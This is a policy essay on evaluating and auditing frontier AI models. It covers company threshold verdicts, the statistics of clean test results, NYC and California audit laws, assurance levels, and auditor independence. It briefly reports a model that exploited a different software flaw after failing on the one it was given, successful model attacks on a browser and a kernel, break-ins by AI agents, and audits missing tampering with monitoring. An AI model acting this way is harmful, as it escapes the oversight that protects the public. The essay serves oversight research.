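| Proceed without extra safeguards | 1.0 | 20 |
| Release with safeguards | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Delay | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Proceeding is never the best choice in this range, and at the upper end it is by far the worst. Which of the other two choices is better depends on where in the range the probability lies, so a short delay for more testing is worthwhile.

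Developers sometimes release a model despite an inconclusive result. On a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored within the range for one of Anthropic's manipulation thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people, and released the model. Both criticisms of the test are fair, but neither is evidence that the model is below the threshold. If a model is presumed dangerous until testing shows it is below the threshold, an inconclusive result does not remove that presumption.

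### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI reached its cybersecurity verdict on GPT-6 Astra in two stages. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level. Before reaching a final answer, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's actions during training, evaluation and use.

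Over the next 25 days, OpenAI collected better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI discounted this because the model might have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it.

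OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke through the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked it to try the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It succeeded against the operating system in less than 12 hours. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

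This kind of verdict was easier to reach because it rested on successful attacks rather than failed ones. Some doubt remained, because OpenAI's definition used the vague word "many" and Irregular's results were less alarming. Given the harm a missed danger could cause, OpenAI was right to treat the threshold as crossed despite that doubt.

### Why Anthropic judged CB-2 not reached

Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1, also from September 1, is harder to support because it depends on what the model failed to do. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not, because it had few new ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

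Specialists in biology and chemistry used the model to plan attacks and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median was 2, and nobody gave a 4. But only three chemistry experts took part. Two found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. Even if all three are typical of their field, up to 63% of such experts could give a 4 without it being surprising that none of these three did.

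Another exercise points the other way. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three with general microbiologists, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans apart. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely closed the gap with the specialists in this scenario. The specialists were not world-leading, and the task was defensive, so this doesn't show that the model meets CB-2. With so few teams, the result is also weak evidence that the two groups performed equally well. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three others, a rank test would have given a one-sided p-value of 0.1.

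*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the verdict rests on perhaps fewer than ten experts and that no outsider checked it. It also questions one of the automated tests, in which the model designed RNA sequences. The model could use a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two or three hours at an estimated $150 to $250 an hour. A larger budget might have raised the model's score.

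The threshold had also changed. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic's old threshold was whether a model could significantly help people develop novel weapons, and the new wording about replacing scarce experts is strictly harder to meet. The change matters for models near the threshold. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card for the earlier Mythos 5, describes the CB-2 verdict as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and adds that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Under the older wording, it would be hard to accept that statement and still conclude that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. Mythos 5.1 is modestly more capable than Mythos 5.

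Anthropic gave the public version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as its predecessor instead of relying on its verdict alone. These safeguards restrict help with dual-use research, so the verdict matters most for the vetted life-science customers who can use Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards. A well-resourced team like the one CB-2 describes would have the best chance of passing that vetting.

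## Reporting the audit and having it checked independently

OpenAI and Anthropic reached their September verdicts on their own models, so most outsiders can judge those verdicts only from what the companies published. A good report lets readers work out for themselves how strong the evidence is.

Kaur proposes a template for reporting clean results, with 22 entries that a developer fills in for each model and each kind of harm. The checklist below condenses the main entries and adds grader error, which the template leaves out. The last column applies the checklist to an invented one-line report, "no harmful outputs in 2,000 prompts".

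| Item | What a report should give | What the one-line report leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The kind of harm, the threat, the model version, its tools and its safeguards | "Harmful" could mean insults or nerve agents |
| Trial unit | Prompt, run or campaign, and the number of answers per prompt | Whether each prompt got one answer or five |
| Counts | Exact numbers of trials and harmful outputs, in the same unit | Whether anyone discarded failed or ambiguous trials |
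| Clustering | The number of templates and the correlation within them | Everything |
| Confidence bound | An exact bound, and another that allows for clustering | Both, though readers can calculate the first |
| Power | The smallest effect the test was meant to detect, fixed in advance, and the chance of detecting it | Everything |
| Control results | How often the same test succeeds on dangerous and on acceptable models | Everything |
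| Grader error | How often the grader misses harmful outputs and flags harmless ones | Everything, including who or what the grader was |
| Claim licensed | The strongest claim that the design supports | Readers may assume that the model is safe |

The one-line report is compatible with three different upper bounds on the harm rate, depending on how correlated the results of the 2,000 prompts are. If the prompts were independent, the bound is 0.15%. If they were 25 versions of each of 80 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 within templates, the beta-binomial bound is about 0.30%. If all versions of a template always give the same result, the bound is 3.7%.

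The count of zero harmful outputs needs explaining, because a grader that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless outputs would have flagged about ten of the 2,000. Either this grader makes far fewer false alarms, perhaps because it flags almost nothing, or somebody reviewed the flags and dismissed them. Readers need to know how many outputs the grader flagged and who, if anyone, dismissed the flags.

The test had an 86% chance of catching at least one harmful output from a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000, but only an 18% chance if the rate was one in 10,000.

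To fill in the last row, Kaur ranks the claims that a clean result can support. Suppose the prompts were independent and an acceptable model has half the harm rate of a dangerous one. If the dangerous rate is one in 100, the 2,000 clean prompts support even the strongest claim, that the odds of danger have fallen a hundredfold. If it is one in 1,000, they support an upper bound and the claim that the odds have halved. If it is one in 10,000, they support only the upper bound.

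A better version of the report would still be short:

> The auditors tested version 3 of the model, with its safeguards on, for working instructions to make a listed nerve agent. They sent 2,000 prompts, 25 from each of 80 templates, and scored one answer to each. The grader flagged 14 answers, but two chemists working separately judged that none of them gave working instructions. The grader also flagged all 300 known harmful answers that the auditors had planted. Given the same prompts, a control model with the capability produced harmful instructions 212 times, and an older model without it never did. With 95% confidence, the harm rate on prompts of this kind is below about 0.3%, assuming a correlation of 0.1 within templates. The test was not designed to detect lower rates, and it did not include attackers who adapt their prompts.

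Kaur's full template also covers how much the prompts differ from each kind of real use, whether the results change when testers reword the prompts, and how well the model resists types of attack that its developer hasn't seen. If the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to detect, the developer should state that clean results can't certify the model and also name the other evidence it relies on.

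Most of this requires little new measurement, but developers rarely publish it. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the nine included enough information to correct for correlated trials.

### What New York City's reviewers missed

Publishing an audit does little good if nobody competent checks it, as New York City found with Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

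The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. In practice, employers first decide for themselves whether their tools are covered. An employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview could conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders can't see how the employer weighs the two.

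New York City's AI audit law requires covered employers to post a summary of the audit on their website. Soon after enforcement began in July 2023, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, reported finding only five companies' results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors. When an employer posts nothing, the public can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't apply to it.

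The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called that enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of them.

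The department had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It depended on complaints to find other violations, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department has committed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper adds that the department's reviewers will interview employers and watch demonstrations of the tools where appropriate, instead of only reading documents.

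A regulator of frontier models could avoid the first problem by deciding itself which models need an audit and publishing the list, so that a missing report is obvious. It could find out how much its reviewers miss by having a second team repeat a random sample of their reviews. It could also give reviewers a few reports with deliberate errors, just as an auditor tests a grader with outputs known to be harmful.

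### What California and the EU require

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The idea behind the law, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), is that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315).

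On September 9, 2026, California added two laws about auditors, neither of which requires a developer to have an audit. AB 1405 sets up a public registry and, from 2029, bans unregistered auditors from checking whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the independence rules bar auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or having interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Auditors also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months.

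AB 1405 also lists what an audit report must contain:

- the scope and objectives
- the results, with supporting documents
- remedies for any deficiencies
- whether the company followed its own safety standards
- the audit's limitations
- a signed statement of compliance

The list doesn't mention a confidence bound, power or control results. An auditor could cover every heading and still give "no harmful outputs in 2,000 prompts" as the main finding.

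The other law, SB 813, lets auditors apply to the state for recognition as independent verification organizations (IVOs). An August copy of the bill, GovBuddy's *SB 813*, defines IVOs as auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the "metrics and methodologies" for doing so. Under this definition, the auditor picks the statistical methods. In an earlier version, described in a California Assembly analysis, a state commission would have published standards and procedures for assessing models.

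If someone sues over harm from a model, a developer's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This sensible compromise avoids the full protection that Raghavan and Kim argued against for bias audits.

California could still set a statistical standard through regulation by requiring auditors to report counts and confidence bounds. An executive order of September 18 brought the deadlines forward, and Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that officials must publish the criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027, and complete key work on the registry by December 1. The software trade group BSA argued that recognizing auditors now is premature, because methods are still developing and the state might favour particular benchmarks too early. BSA is right that nobody knows the best way to test for help with a biological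 weapon, but the methods for calculating confidence bounds from counts are decades old, and the state could require these figures without choosing a benchmark.

The same order convened four experts, whose recommendations Governor Gavin Newsom released on November 18. Random Lengths News reports that under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that California would license verification organizations and could revoke the licences of those without enough independence or expertise. The recommendations are not law, but legislators could introduce bills based on them from December 7.

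The EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to independent external evaluation of their most advanced models, but it does not quantify the margins that determine which models are exempt. Under both the Code and California's two new laws, developers and auditors have to choose their own statistical standards.

### Four levels of assurance

Even a report with flawless statistics is of little use if the developer gave the auditor a different model from the one it released. Auditors with more access can rule this out more confidently. Brundage and colleagues, in a proposal led by the auditing institute AVERI, define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) and give rough cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

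| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal information | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
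| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and relevant internal communications; continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring system or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

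Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. This would catch a developer that published only its most favourable results. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026. AAL-4 is meant to be strong enough to verify a treaty between countries that don't trust each other.

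Current practice can fall short even of AAL-1, as it did when SecureBio had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra.

The levels measure how little the auditor has to take on trust, which is separate from how much the tests can detect. In Brundage and colleagues' example of an AAL-1 conclusion, a three-week evaluation finds no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Without the number of attempts, the token budget and the results on a control model, that conclusion has the same faults as the one-line report. More access alone wouldn't fix them, because ten failed attacks leave the same 26% upper bound however much the auditor can see. A report should therefore give both the assurance level and the statistics.

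### Whether private auditors can be independent

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for licensed private auditors in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, pointing out that the public knows about the summer's break-ins by AI agents only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic discovered its own incidents months after they happened, when it reviewed its records following OpenAI's announcement. No independent body would have found the incidents or made the companies report them. Unlike AI companies, aircraft makers and drug companies don't have the final say on whether their own tests are good enough.

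Freedman and Hadfield favour a model in which the government sets safety outcomes and licenses private organizations to check whether developers achieve them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a competitive market that developers join voluntarily, in return for a trusted signal and more legal certainty. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would instead require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Supporters argue that private specialists understand the technology better than officials do and can update their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. Both writers have a stake in the idea, since Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes it, and Hadfield helped develop it and sat on California's expert panel.

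The critics' main example is the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate packages of loans. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, writes that a bank that didn't get the top rating could take its business to a more lenient agency. The government certified the agencies, but any penalty was years away, while refusing a client cost them money immediately. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI might even prefer a lenient auditor, because other people would bear much of the harm.

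Letting developers choose their auditors could make a dangerous model much more likely to pass. Suppose there are ten licensed auditors. Nine would each pass a dangerous model 5% of the time, and the tenth would do so 50% of the time. If the state assigns an auditor at random, a dangerous model passes 9.5% of the time. If the developer knows which auditor is lenient and chooses that one, the model passes 50% of the time. Honest auditors can also feel pressure. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies to get more work.

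The credit-rating comparison counts most strongly against letting the developer pick and pay the auditor. It doesn't show that self-assessment is better, since a developer checking its own model has an even stronger interest in the result. The problem to solve is how to remove the developer's control over the auditor.

### Pooled funding, assigned auditors and secret tests

One remedy is to stop developers from paying their auditors directly. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay into a common pool that would fund the evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Brundage and colleagues would likewise require that funding for AAL-3 audits come from outside the audited company.

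Pooled funding leaves the developer in control of access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, says evaluators have told her they need to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. An auditor would need a legal right of access as well as independent pay. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff, and to let the evaluators keep editorial control.

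California's expert panel recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Scholl objects that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. That is a real drawback, but officials could assign more work to auditors who perform well on positive controls, so that auditors compete to detect dangers rather than to please developers. If one team finds the dangerous ability in nine of ten disguised control models and another finds it in five, the first should get more audits.

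AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. Insurance would work better for moderate harms than for catastrophes, which could cost far more than any insurer can pay. It may also depend on independent auditors, since Freedman and Hadfield say insurers currently have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic AI risks.

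Independent auditors need tests that developers can't prepare for. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain held-out sets of prompts under controlled access, because developers can train on public test sets until the scores stop being informative. But a prompt is no longer secret once the auditor has sent it to the developer's servers. The auditor should run the most sensitive prompts where the developer can't read them, or use each one in only one audit.

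Secrecy makes the auditor's work harder to check, and Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge their quality. Auditors could release harmless prompts after retiring them and let other licensed auditors inspect the rest. The auditor can publish the number of templates, the control results and the grader's error rates immediately, because they reveal little about individual prompts.

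Making audits compulsory may also change how companies treat them. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to meet a legal requirement, while Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can prevent audits that are only for show. The outcome depends largely on what the law requires. A developer can comply with a weak test if the law requires only a signed report, but if it also requires a stated level of statistical power and a test that works on a control model, even a minimal audit is informative.
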